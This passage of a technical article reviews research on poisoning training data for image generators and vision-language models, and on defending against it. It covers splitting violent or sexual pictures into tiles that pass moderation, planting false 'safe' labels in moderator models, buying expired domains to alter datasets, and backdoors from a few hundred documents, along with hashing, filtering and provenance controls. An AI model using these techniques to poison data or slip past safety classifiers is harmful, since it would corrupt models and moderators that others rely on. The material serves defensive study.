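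A small number of poisoned samples may not be safe either. Wang and colleagues found no successful copies when they put six poisoned samples among 10,000 harmless ones. When Yang and colleagues put six among 500, the original method failed again, but a modified version succeeded in 12.73% of the generated pictures. The share of poisoned data is also a poor predictor of success by itself. Six samples among 500 and 118 among 10,000 both make up about 1.2% of the data, but the original method failed in the first case and succeeded 15.67% of the time in the second.

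Yang and colleagues still attacked only versions 1.1 to 1.5 of Stable Diffusion. They made the pictures in the Style collection with a newer generator, FLUX.1-dev, but did not attack it. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of SilentBadDiffusion on a newer generator. Newer models generally follow complicated prompts better, which should help the attack if Wang and colleagues are right about composition. Larger and cleaner training sets should hinder it, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

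Neither study tested violent or otherwise harmful pictures. The mechanism does not depend on copyright, so it might also work for a harmful picture made up of recognisable, harmless-looking elements. Wang and colleagues note that their method assumes the picture can be divided in this way. Many harmful pictures may not meet that condition, because one of their elements may be harmful by itself and a per-sample filter could detect it.

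### Keeping lawful concepts apart

Composition can also produce harmful pictures when nobody has poisoned the data. The most serious example is child sexual abuse material. A generator trained on ordinary pictures of children and on lawful adult sexual content may be able to combine the two, even if its builders removed every illegal image.

Child-safety organisations therefore advise developers to keep these concepts apart. In *Safety by Design for Generative AI Principles* (2024), the child-protection nonprofit Thorn and the organisation All Tech Is Human tell developers of open models to make their best efforts not to include both kinds of material in the same training data. Thorn rates the expected effect as significant and expects separation to hinder both people who misuse a model as released and people who train it further first. It also acknowledges that researchers do not yet fully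 understand when and how models combine concepts.

Polgar (2024), in *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI among the companies that joined the initiative. A company that joined may not separate its data, because the document recommends separation as one way to apply the principles. Thorn writes in its progress report, *Safety by Design* (2025), that companies had filtered several training sets for abuse material, but that removing it "isn't enough" and more companies need measures against composition. The companies supplied much of the underlying data, and Thorn did not verify it.

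To keep a model from combining two concepts, a developer can remove either one from the training data. Runway, which makes generative tools for creative work, tries to remove sexual content. McDowell (2026) writes in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that the company uses several kinds of screening to avoid training on sexual content involving minors or adults. The post gives no detection rates, so outsiders cannot judge how complete the removal is. An earlier attempt gives some reason for doubt. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out images that a classifier rated as highly explicit, but other researchers later showed that the models could still generate explicit pictures.

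### Testing whether removal works

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested removing pictures of children from the training data rather than sexually explicit pictures. They chose this partly because "person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". A more drastic filter would remove all pictures of people. An earlier research team tried this and could no longer get its model to draw a person, but few users would want such a generator.

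In concept filtering, the developer tries to remove every image-text pair whose image shows a given concept, then trains the model on what is left. An automatic detector has to decide which images show the concept, and Creţu and colleagues found that no available detector could find them all.

One study compared more than 20 methods for detecting children in pictures, using collections that people had labelled by hand. The methods included age estimators, vision-language models, keyword lists and a language model that read the captions. On the larger collection, which held about 10,000 pictures of people, the best method that used only captions found 59% of the pictures with a child. The best method that used only the image found 88%. Combining image and caption raised the rate to 93.9%, the highest in the study, but the combined detector also flagged 35% of the pictures without a child,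 and almost two out of three of the pictures it flagged were false alarms.

A 6% gap leaves many pictures in the data. Creţu and colleagues estimate that at least 9,800 pictures of children remained in a data set of 2.3 million after filtering. In another data set, of 34 million pictures, the filter worked less well and about 519,000 remained. In data sets of billions, millions would remain. The researchers did not use a more accurate combination on the set of 34 million because they estimated that it would need 11,920 days of processing and cost about $23,400.

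Detection rates do not show what a trained model can do, so the researchers trained generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of both data sets. They could not test for abuse material for legal and ethical reasons, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, and asked people to judge whether the generated pictures showed one.

They measured difficulty by the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success. If a single attempt succeeds with probability r, the required number is the smallest n for which

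1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

The filtered models needed at most 12 attempts, which corresponds to a success rate of 22% to 24% per attempt, so filtering fell far short of disabling the capability. It did have some effect, since the unfiltered models succeeded more readily and people judged the children generated by the filtered models to be at least six years older. The model trained on the larger data set needed fewer attempts than the other, so commercial models trained on billions of pairs may be even harder to protect by filtering.

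Filtering worked less well for open models, whose parameters anyone can download and change, because further training restored nearly all of the lost ability. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters offer limited protection to closed models and none to open ones. This casts doubt on Thorn's advice, which is aimed at open models and assumes that separation will make later changes harder. The advice may still be worth following, since leaving both concepts in the data gives no protection, but a developer should not treat following it as sufficient reason to release a model openly.

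Better detectors would not fully solve this problem. To simulate perfect filtering, the researchers used a version of Stable Diffusion released before a certain Pokémon character existed. More than a hundred attempts to make the model draw the character failed, which suggests that removing a subject completely from the training data can work against someone who only writes prompts. After further training, however, the model could draw the character, including with glasses on.

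The use of children wearing glasses as a substitute concept limits how far these findings apply. Those pictures show faces, and the children are clothed. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that abuse material is more complex and that a model's abilities may differ between the two. The models could also have learned the combination directly, because the filter missed some pictures of children, and a few of those children may have been wearing glasses. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when a developer uses a realistic, leaky filter than of composition alone. The researchers also tested filtering by itself, while companies that run closed models usually add checks on prompts and outputs.

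### What filtering removes by accident

The filter deleted about 27% of each data set, and most of the deleted pictures contained no children. Some of the damage came from these mistaken deletions, and some from correctly deleting pictures of children, because those pictures also contained mothers, playgrounds and other things that a generator should be able to draw.

Creţu and colleagues asked the models for a woman, a mother and a playground. On the larger data set, which contains only pictures with a detected face, the filtered model had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and its pictures of women and mothers looked more like paintings. The filtered models for both data sets also made mothers look older. A standard measure of overall image quality showed no significant change in most comparisons, so a developer who relied on it could easily miss these losses.

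The researchers then tried detectors that raised fewer false alarms but missed slightly more of their targets. On the larger data set, this corrected the mothers' ages and the women's painted look. On the smaller one, it led to fewer recognisable playgrounds and more mothers who looked painted, problems that the stricter filter had not caused.

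## Assessing how exposed a training run is

Filters cost money and remove useful data, so a developer should first find out how easily fragments could get into a training run. The first step is to list every data source, including the data behind any pretrained model that the run builds on. For each source, the developer checks who can add or change samples and how many samples one contributor can place. The training stage also matters, because the same fragments make up a much larger share of a fine-tuning set than of a pretraining set, and later training may weaken what a model learned earlier.

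### Routes into the data

Anyone with a website can offer pictures and text to a web crawl. A poisoner who does this controls both the picture and the text in each pair, but can't be sure that the crawler will visit the site or that the pairs will survive filtering. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) observe that most research on poisoning simply assumes that the adversary can alter the data. They looked for cases in which an adversary would know in advance which web pages a data set includes.

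A training run is exposed if it uses a third-party data set that consists of links. LAION-400M contains about 400 million pairs of captions and web addresses but no pictures, so each user has to download the pictures from the original sites. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one decides which picture the next user receives. In 2023, a buyer could control 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M, or about 40,000, for no more than $60 a year. New collections have the same weakness. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its pictures were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

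The buyer of a domain can't change the captions, because they are part of the published list. Visual stitching, as researchers have tested it, depends on fragments sharing text, but a poisoner using this route would have to work with captions other people wrote. The route therefore suits complete pictures better than fragments. Carlini and colleagues also searched LAION-400M and an older dataset, CC3M, for signs that somebody had already used this route, and found no malicious case.

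Later changes to the original websites don't affect a third-party data set delivered as finished files, but its supplier or any contributor could have altered the samples before delivery.

When users upload the data, they often choose both the picture and the text, and the format doesn't stop one person from sending thousands of pairs. But the operator knows which account sent each pair and can limit how many it accepts from each account.

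A fine-tuning service gives one contributor the most control, because the customer supplies the entire training set. OpenAI allows up to 50,000 examples with images in a training file and ten images in each example, according to its guide *Vision fine-tuning*, so one file can hold half a million images. Microsoft allows 64 images per example in a similar service, and Google Cloud's *Image tuning* lists a limit of 30. A provider that wants to limit the number of fragments therefore has to count images as well as examples. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning platform to new users in May 2026, according to an update to its *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* (2024), but existing customers could continue to train models for some months.

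The provider of such a service has to consider that a customer may be the poisoner or may have unknowingly bought poisoned data. An honest customer has to consider the same two possibilities for its own suppliers.

### How much other data surrounds the fragments

The safety experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives a convenient size for a small attack. Its 20 pictures, at 64 tiles each, left this many tiles after moderation:

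20 × 64 × 0.91 ≈ 1,165

If these 1,165 tiles were part of a larger training set, their share would depend on its size:

| Total samples | Share that are fragments | One fragment in every |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2.3% | 43 samples |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 86 samples |
| 1 million | 0.12% | 858 samples |
| 1 billion | about 0.0001% | 858,000 samples |

Tiles from any one picture would be rarer still. On average, about 58 of a picture's 64 tiles pass moderation, so in a training set of a billion pairs, about one pair in 17 million would contain a tile from that picture.

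Nobody knows how much of the effect would remain at these shares. Judging by their description, Zhou and colleagues trained models on the tiles without mixing in a large clean data set. The closest they came to adding other material was in one version of the safety experiment, which included tiles from 20 animal pictures with the false label "unsafe". The effect of dilution is the main untested question about split-content poisoning of VLMs, and it matters more for a pretraining run than anything the experiments measured.

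### Whether a fixed number of samples is enough

A share of 0.0001% may still be a concern, and the best reason to think so comes from text models. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a backdoor's success depends on the share of poisoned data or the number of poisoned documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number matters more.

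The researchers pretrained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more clean text, as is usual, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. Each training set also included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough.

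A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens on average, a token being a word or part of a word. For the largest model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, the poisoned share was

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

For the smallest model it was 0.0035%, about 20 times as much, and the backdoor worked about equally well in both.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and GPT-3.5 to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. In the Llama tests, they increased the clean data from 1,000 samples to 100,000, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples. Companies often collect fine-tuning data through outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, though Souly and colleagues note that how practical this would be is less well studied.

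Comparable evidence exists for image-text pairs. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the data, without changing the captions, then trained a CLIP-type model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they intended in 60% of cases. When they tried to make a safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsuitable, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

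These results may not carry over to fragments. Each of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents contained the complete lesson, because it paired the trigger with the gibberish that should follow it. A tile of bare wall contains only a small part of the lesson, and the model has to combine it with other tiles. The clean text was also unlikely to contradict what the poisoned documents taught about the trigger. A fragment labelled "safe" competes with every clean sample that uses the word properly and every truthful description of a violent picture. An invented code would have less competition, so a test that used only codes might understate how much dilution matters for ordinary labels.

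In SilentBadDiffusion, the attack on image generators, the poisoned pictures also carried only one element each, but their share of the training data did matter. With their number held constant, success fell to about 1% as their share fell to 0.20%. Perhaps dilution weakens an attack more when each sample carries only part of what the model has to learn. The experiments used three different kinds of model and measured success in different ways, so this is only a plausible reading.

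Souly and colleagues also list limits that apply to text. They studied a narrow set of backdoors and did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the safety training that normally follows. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. The rate depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned samples, and they could not explain why.

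Researchers could answer much of this for fragments by keeping the number of tiles fixed, adding ordinary image-text pairs in steps, and repeating the full-picture and name tests at each step. They could start with harmless pictures labeled with invented codes, then use harmless pictures labeled with common words. Until somebody publishes such a test, a small percentage is not good evidence that a run is safe.

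### Controls on sources

Official advice on training data has become more detailed since 2025. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, treats poisoning mainly as a supply-chain problem. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) is New Zealand's edition of guidance that agencies from eight countries issued together in March 2026. Their recommended controls are a reasonable starting point, though neither document is specifically about fragments.

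The first is to record where each sample came from and what happened to it afterwards. The NSA recommends a signed log in which people can add entries but can't change old ones undetected. If a developer crops a picture and keeps the result, the crop should get its own entry documenting the change. A good log would show that 64 tiles came from one picture if the picture was cut up after it entered the system, but a poisoner would cut it up beforehand.

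Hashes and signatures protect a snapshot, a fixed version of the data set. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. If a curator publishes the hash of every picture, users can discard any download that does not match. A digital signature shows who approved that version. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six data sets the researchers had examined began to publish picture hashes. Users who check these hashes can detect pictures that an attacker has replaced by taking over an expired domain.

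The check can discard most of an old data set. CC3M originally had 3.3 million pictures, and 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched the original files. Most of the rest had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures, but a strict check would discard them all. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an adversary can design a different picture that passes.

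Limiting how many samples each contributor can submit makes a large attack more work. With a limit of 50 samples per account, a poisoner would need 24 accounts to place 1,165 fragments. Placing one picture's 58 tiles would take only two accounts, so a limit that stops a large attack can still allow a small one. Limits also fail against a person who can open accounts freely, unless the operator verifies identities or looks for linked accounts.

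Quarantine means keeping new data apart until somebody has examined it. NCSC-NZ recommends storing outside data on isolated systems and testing it before moving it to internal ones. Waiting alone can help when other people are correcting the source. Carlini and colleagues estimated that if Wikipedia held its snapshots for a day instead of five minutes, editors would reverse 90% of malicious edits in time, up from 50%. But editors reverse edits when they can see something wrong, so a day's wait does little about an image tile that shows only bare wall, which nobody has a reason to report.

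For web crawls, the NSA suggests trusting an image-text pair only if it appears on many different websites. This would probably exclude most fragments, since a poisoner would have to publish each one on many sites. It would also exclude much ordinary data, including most private photographs and small shops' product pictures. A developer who tries it has to count the websites before removing duplicates, because deduplication deletes the copies being counted.

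Souly and colleagues' results weaken another NSA recommendation, which is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned samples and the model "forgets" them. The NSA limits this advice to cases with few poisoned samples, but 250 documents is a small number, and 20 times as much clean text did not help. Training on clean data after the poisoned samples looks more promising than mixing more clean data in with them, though the evidence comes from one kind of text backdoor.

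None of these controls detects fragments in data from a trusted source. If a reputable supplier accepts fragments from one of its own contributors, it will sign them with the rest of the data and every hash will match. NCSC-NZ acknowledges that such checks only compare the data with what the source published and cannot reveal earlier changes. The NSA also recommends asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, but an honest supplier could certify data that contains fragments because nobody knows they are there.

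A record of origin is still useful in that case. If somebody later identifies one fragment, the developer can find the other samples from the same contributor and the models trained on them. Without the record, the developer may have to search the whole data set or discard it.

### A fine-tuning service and a web crawl compared

Suppose a retailer wants a VLM that checks pictures from sellers on its website. It sends 50,000 pairs to a fine-tuning service. Its staff produced 35,000 of them, and 300 sellers supplied the other 15,000, choosing both the pictures and the labels. Another company is pretraining a VLM on a billion pairs, 900 million from a new web crawl and 100 million from an old list of links.

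| | Fine-tuning run | Pretraining run |
|---|---|---|
| Who can supply picture and text | Staff and 300 sellers | Anyone with a website |
| Share of the set taken by 1,165 fragments | 2.3% | About 0.0001% |
| Sources needed with a limit of 50 pairs each | 24 seller accounts | 24 domains |
| Training that follows | Usually none | Fine-tuning, often by several companies |
| Who would use a poisoned model | The retailer | Everyone who builds on the model |

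The retailer's run is closer to the conditions in which researchers have seen stitching succeed, and without a limit on pairs per seller, a single seller could place all 1,165 fragments. It is also easier to protect, because the retailer knows who its sellers are, can limit each to 50 pairs and can hold back new accounts. It could also have its staff write the labels, which would stop a seller from attaching the same strange code to every tile. Staff labeling would not prevent the "safe" attack, because the staff would give most tiles the same label. If the 15,000 uploads add little to the model's accuracy, leaving them out is the surest solution.

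If the list's publisher provides hashes, the pretraining company can check the pictures at the 100 million links against them. If the list has aged as CC3M did, about 33 million pictures will pass. The crawl is harder to check because there is no trusted original to compare it with. A limit of 50 pairs per domain would barely hinder a determined poisoner, and the company would lose nearly everything from large photograph sites. The NSA advises organisations that lack the resources to examine web-crawled data not to use it for now, but a company that needs a billion pairs has few other places to get them.

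On present evidence, the retailer has more reason than the pretraining company to expect an attack of this size to work, and it can reduce the risk this week with little effort. The pretraining company's risk is less certain, but a successful attack there would affect many more people. Controls on its sources will not remove much of that risk, so it should put more of its effort into comparing samples across the data set and testing the finished model.

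## What screening one sample at a time catches and misses

Developers commonly screen a single image-text pair in four ways. They can compare the image against lists of known illegal images, run a classifier on the image's content, search the caption for suspicious words, or score how well the image and caption match. All four are useful on complete images, but fragments of an image can get past each of them.

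### Matching against known images

Hash matching finds copies of images that somebody has already identified as illegal. Child-protection organisations, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, keep lists of hashes of child sexual abuse material, or CSAM. A developer hashes every training image and removes any whose hash is on a list. This takes both matching software and a list, and OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* warns that some services supply only one.

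Cryptographic hashes find only exact copies of an image, while the perceptual hashes in tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA can also match resized or compressed ones. With either kind, a developer can remove illegal images without anyone having to look at them.

The best-documented clean-up is that of LAION-5B, a public list of 5.8 billion web images with captions. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* announced in December 2023 that the list included hundreds of known abuse images. The investigators found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. LAION, the nonprofit that publishes the list, withdrew it and compared it with about 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations. LAION (2024) reports removing 2,236 links, or 0.000038% of the total. It could do this without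 opening any links because it had stored a hash of every image in early 2023 to guard against the kind of poisoning Carlini and colleagues had described.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to abuse material known to its partners. That seems too strong, because LAION matched exact hashes, which miss resized copies. The Stanford investigators also used perceptual hashes and suspected almost a thousand more cases, though some may have been false alarms. No hash list includes pictures that nobody has reported yet.

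Perceptual matching, by contrast, requires the developer to choose how similar two hashes must be to count as a match, and a loose threshold produces false matches. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* reports that Amazon scanned public web data for its models in 2025 with what it called an "over-inclusive threshold". The scan flagged 1,098,047 images. In a letter to a US senator, Amazon (2026) said human reviewers had confirmed only 4,376 of them, or about one real match for every 250 false ones. Amazon had reported all the flagged images to NCMEC, whose *Generative AI (GAI)* page describes these 1.1 million reports as containing no actionable information. Amazon has since added further filters to reduce the errors.

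Amazon reports that 99.60% of the flagged images were false positives. The share of clean images wrongly flagged may have been tiny, but nobody outside Amazon can calculate it, because the letter does not give the total number of images scanned.

Hash matching offers little protection against fragments. A tile is a new file with a new cryptographic hash, and the perceptual hash of one sixty-fourth of a picture usually differs greatly from the hash of the whole. A child-protection organisation could add tiles to its list, but it would have to guess how a poisoner had cut the picture. These lists also cover only abuse material, so they would not include a bloody scene from a film, even uncut.

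### Classifiers that judge what an image shows

A classifier can flag a harmful picture that nobody has reported before. ShieldGemma 2, an open moderation model from Google with four billion parameters, receives an image together with a written policy, such as a ban on gratuitous violence. It then has to answer whether the image violates the policy. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) gives the formula that turns the model's probabilities for the answers "Yes" and "No" into a score. With one adjustable setting, the temperature, at its neutral value of 1, the formula is

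score = (p_yes + α) / (p_yes + p_no + 2α)

The number α pulls uncertain scores towards one half. If p_yes is 0.6, p_no is 0.2 and α is 0.1, the score is 0.7/1.0, or 0.7. The developer chooses the threshold above which to remove an image, so the same model can serve as a strict or lenient filter.

Google tested the model on about 500 computer-generated pictures for each of three policies. It caught 90% of the violent pictures, 90% of the sexual ones and 92% of those showing dangerous content, such as bomb-making. Its precision, the share of flagged pictures that broke the policy, was 80%, 88% and 96% respectively. The model did worse on UnsafeBench, an outside collection that also includes real photographs. Its score for sexual pictures, which combines precision and recall, was 64 there, compared with 89 in Google's own test. So a developer should test a classifier on a sample of the actual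 training data before relying on published figures.

The OpenAI Moderation API works similarly. Its model, built on GPT-4o, gives an image a score between 0 and 1 in each category of harm. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide gives the example of a frame from a war film, which the tool flagged with scores of 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence.

Only six of the tool's 13 categories cover images: two for violence, one for sexual content and three for self-harm. In the other seven, an image submitted without text scores 0 whatever it shows, and a developer could easily mistake this for a clean result. One of these seven is sexual content involving minors. OpenAI offers a separate classifier for such images only to approved organisations, and it tells developers not to send suspected abuse material to the general tool.

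The general tool seems to have changed little since Zhou and colleagues tested it in 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page still listed only one dated model that accepts images, a version from September 2024.

Both tools assess only the image they receive, so they work better on a complete violent scene than on its fragments. Google says ShieldGemma 2 classifies single images and is not designed for sequences of images and text. Its scope also excludes pictures that are harmful only because of the text printed on them, where the harm again comes from a combination, in this case of picture and text.

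### Keywords and image-text agreement

A keyword filter removes a pair if its caption contains suspicious words. It takes little compute because it doesn't process the image, but web captions are often vague or wrong. In its clean-up, LAION therefore removed a pair if an image classifier gave the image a score above 0.95 and the caption contained words from lists that child-protection organisations had recommended. This removed 65 million pairs, or 1.1% of the data set. For a second edition, meant to exclude most sexual content, LAION lowered the threshold to 0.45, which brought the total removed to 176 million pairs.

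LAION writes that it chose 0.95 because none of the identified abuse images had scored lower, but in its own log of the investigation it mentions 92 samples that did. It concludes that current filters alone are "not reliable enough" to keep abuse material out of web-scale data and recommends using hash lists as well.

Combining caption and image can help with whole pictures. In Creţu and colleagues' tests, a detector that did this found about 94% of pictures with children. Combining them helps much less with fragments, because neither the fragment nor its caption looks suspicious. A caption such as "safe", or an invented code, contains no word that a keyword filter would flag.

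An agreement score measures how well a caption fits its picture, usually as the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. According to a presentation by LAION, it kept an English pair in LAION-5B only if the score was above 0.28, and used 0.26 for other languages. A filter like this can remove a photograph of a dog captioned "red sports car", whether the error is an accident or an attack. But the score doesn't measure harm, so a violent picture with an accurate caption should score well, and so should the poisoned samples in SilentBadDiffusion, whose captions describe their pictures correctly.

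The effect on visual stitching is harder to predict. Neither "safe" nor an invented code describes any picture well, so many tiles with such text might score below 0.28, and the filter would remove them as badly captioned without detecting that they belonged together. Zhou and colleagues did not test an agreement filter, so a web-crawled data set that uses one may be better protected than their results suggest. But much fine-tuning data consists of questions about pictures with answers such as "yes" or "two", which also describe no picture well. A developer who applied a threshold of 0.28 to those answers would probably lose much of the data.

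A minimum image size, which dataset builders usually set for quality, could also remove very small tiles, but not larger fragments.

### The experiment with violent and sexual pictures

Zhou and colleagues ran the most direct test of per-sample moderation against fragments. They took ten sexual pictures from a safety benchmark and ten violent ones from horror films. They chose pictures that the OpenAI tool would flag, so its perfect result on the whole pictures doesn't measure its recall. ShieldGemma 2 flagged 19 of the 20.

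The researchers cut each picture into 4, 16 or 64 tiles, submitted every tile to the OpenAI tool and discarded the ones it flagged. With 64 tiles per picture, the tool removed about 115 of the 1,280 tiles. This left the 1,165 used in the earlier calculation, an average of about 58 per picture, though a close-up of a wound probably lost more tiles than a scene with a small figure in a large room. Zhou and colleagues note that many of the remaining tiles still showed features that become dangerous when combined with others.

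They then fine-tuned VLMs on the remaining tiles, using three versions of the labels:

| Version | Labelled "safe" | Labelled "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Violent pictures | Sexual pictures |
| 2 | Sexual pictures | Violent pictures |
| 3 | All 20 violent and sexual pictures | 20 pictures of animals |

Every version needed both labels, because a model trained only on the word "safe" might learn to answer "safe" to everything. That would look like a successful attack but would have nothing to do with the tiles.

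With only two possible labels, the planted label ranks either 0 or 1, so the mean rank is the share of pictures for which the attack failed. A mean rank of 0.2 over 20 pictures would mean that the model ranked the planted label first for 16 of them. Random guessing would give a mean rank of 0.5 on average.

Moderation weakened the attack. Qwen2-VL 7B, whose results Zhou and colleagues describe in most detail, had worse mean ranks after training on the filtered tiles than on the full set, whether it was given the whole picture or a written description of it. But it still did much better than chance in both tests. The number of tiles made little difference because two effects roughly cancelled out. Models learn more easily from large tiles, but the moderation tool also removes more of them.

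With only 20 pictures, a model that guessed would have a mean rank between 0.3 and 0.7 about 96% of the time, so a single result of 0.4 would prove little. The researchers repeated the training, which guards against a lucky run, but an unusual choice of pictures could still skew the results.

The attack worked best in version 3. Zhou and colleagues explain that a model already tends to call violence unsafe and animals safe, so training only has to swap the two labels. Before training, the model would therefore prefer the opposite of the planted label for most pictures, and its mean rank would start closer to 1 than to 0.5, the level expected by chance. To get the mean rank below 0.5, training on the tiles had to reverse judgements that the model already made correctly.

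The experiment is weaker evidence that models join the pieces of a particular picture. In the tests with harmless pictures, each picture had its own code, but here ten or more shared a label. A model could therefore do well by learning what tiles from violent pictures have in common, without connecting any tile to the rest of its picture. This hardly matters to someone protecting a training set, since the false label gets through either way.

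The models learned a wrong safety label. They did not learn to draw the scenes, since a VLM produces only text, and there is no sign that they learned anything new about violence or sex. Zhou and colleagues call what the models acquired "harmful knowledge", which could mislead readers. A false label can still do damage if a company uses the VLM as a moderator, because it might approve the pictures it is supposed to stop. It might approve other violent pictures too, but the researchers tested only the pictures from the experiment and descriptions of them.

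### Why a rule for single samples cannot judge a set

Better classifiers would catch more of the revealing tiles, but there is a limit that no improvement can remove. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, state it formally for filters that check what a language model writes. Let P be the set of permissible texts. The filter passes a text x if x belongs to P and otherwise replaces it with something harmless, such as a refusal. A forbidden text w may consist of permissible parts:

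w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ), where every eᵢ belongs to P

S is the structure that puts the parts together. A user can ask for e₁ in one conversation and e₂ in another, and the filter will pass each part because it never receives w. Glukhov and colleagues call this a Mosaic Prompt. In their main example, a user assembles ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, from functions that are individually harmless. They credit Isaac Asimov with a very similar idea, a loophole in his laws of robotics in which several robots each do something that seems innocent and together poison a human.

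The same reasoning applies to training data. Suppose a rule keeps or removes each sample based on that sample alone, and every fragment of a harmful picture could also appear in some harmless data set. If the rule never removes anything from a harmless data set, it must keep every fragment, and therefore the whole harmful collection. This is true whether the screener is a keyword list, a classifier or a careful human reviewer.

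Real data doesn't perfectly meet either of the proof's two conditions. Some fragments would look harmful anywhere, which is presumably why the OpenAI tool flagged 9% of the tiles. Developers also accept that a filter will remove some harmless samples. The proof therefore shows that per-sample moderation can't catch fragments that would be unremarkable elsewhere without also removing ordinary data, but it doesn't show that such moderation is useless.

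It also does not show that an attack will succeed. In the case Glukhov and colleagues describe, the user has to know how to put the parts together. They point out that single letters are permissible parts of every forbidden text, but a user who already knows how to arrange them learns nothing from receiving them. In a poisoned training set, the model has to join the pieces, and very small ones may carry too little information, as the name test with 64 tiles suggested. A poisoner therefore needs pieces small enough to pass moderation but large enough for the model to join.

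The limit applies only to rules that consider one item at a time. Glukhov and colleagues did not analyse filters that consider many inputs and outputs, though they expect Mosaic Prompts to work against those too. The builder of a training set is in a better position than the provider of a chatbot, because the builder can compare all the samples before training starts, while a chatbot has to answer the first request before the second arrives.

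### Whether a stricter threshold would help

Lowering the threshold, so that a classifier removes an image at the slightest sign of violence, would catch some of the tiles that now get through. A dark stain that scores 0.3 passes a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.2. But a tile of bare wall would score about the same as a wall in an advertisement for a flat, so the developer could not remove the tile without also removing the advertisement.

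*ShieldGemma 2* compares Google's model on violent pictures with LlavaGuard, another open moderation model, and GPT-4o mini, a small general model from OpenAI, using the same policy for all three. The third column below is calculated from the published precision and recall and the 32% share of violent pictures in Google's test.

| Classifier | Violent pictures caught, Google's test | Harmless pictures flagged, Google's test | Harmless pictures flagged, UnsafeBench |
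|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 90% | 10% | 4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 70% | 38% |
| LlavaGuard | 100% | 71% | 60% |

The table compares three different classifiers, so it doesn't show exactly what would happen if a developer made one of them stricter. Both collections were also designed to test safety filters, and ordinary web images would probably cause fewer false alarms. Even so, the two classifiers that caught every violent picture did so by flagging a large part of everything else. Those were complete pictures, and catching most of the tiles would require a filter that reacts to much fainter signs.

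Suppose a stricter setting removes half of all tiles and 10% of harmless images. In a set of one million images that includes the 1,280 tiles, the filter would remove almost 100,000 harmless images and 640 tiles, leaving 32 tiles from each picture. Nobody has tested whether 32 would be enough to plant a label, but models in the harmless-picture experiments still learned codes after the researchers removed the clearer tiles.

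The losses would also be uneven. A filter that reacts to any hint of blood or bare skin would be more likely to remove medical photographs, news pictures, butchers' displays and beach scenes than pictures of cars or furniture. The trained model could then be worse at recognising injuries, which would be a problem if it were meant to moderate images.

A strict threshold can still be worth using on a small data set. The retailer in the earlier example receives 15,000 pictures from sellers, so a false-positive rate of 10% would produce about 1,500 unnecessary flags, which its staff could check by hand. For the company pretraining a model on a billion pairs, the same rate would produce 100 million, too many to check. The company would have to delete the flagged pairs unseen or choose a more lenient threshold.

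Whatever the threshold, the developer should keep a record of what the filter flags. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the OpenAI tool flagged nearly six tiles per picture on average. Each flagged tile had the same label as the ones that passed, and in a real data set it might also have come from the same contributor. A developer who deletes the flagged tiles without recording them loses the best available clue for finding the 1,165 that passed.

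## Linking related samples before judging them

A tile that a classifier flags can lead a developer to tiles the classifier missed, if the developer can link them. The developer first groups samples that seem to belong together, then judges each group as a whole by counting its flags or looking at all its pictures at once. Zhou and colleagues call for moderation that goes beyond the single sample, but they tested only tile-by-tile filtering. Research on copy detection, the search for altered copies of a picture, gives some idea of how well grouping might work.

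### What can link two fragments

The simplest way to link samples is by contributor. A developer with good contributor records can group everything from one account or website without analysing any images. This method fails if the fragments came from many accounts. It also works poorly for very large sources, because a million photographs from one website have little to do with one another.

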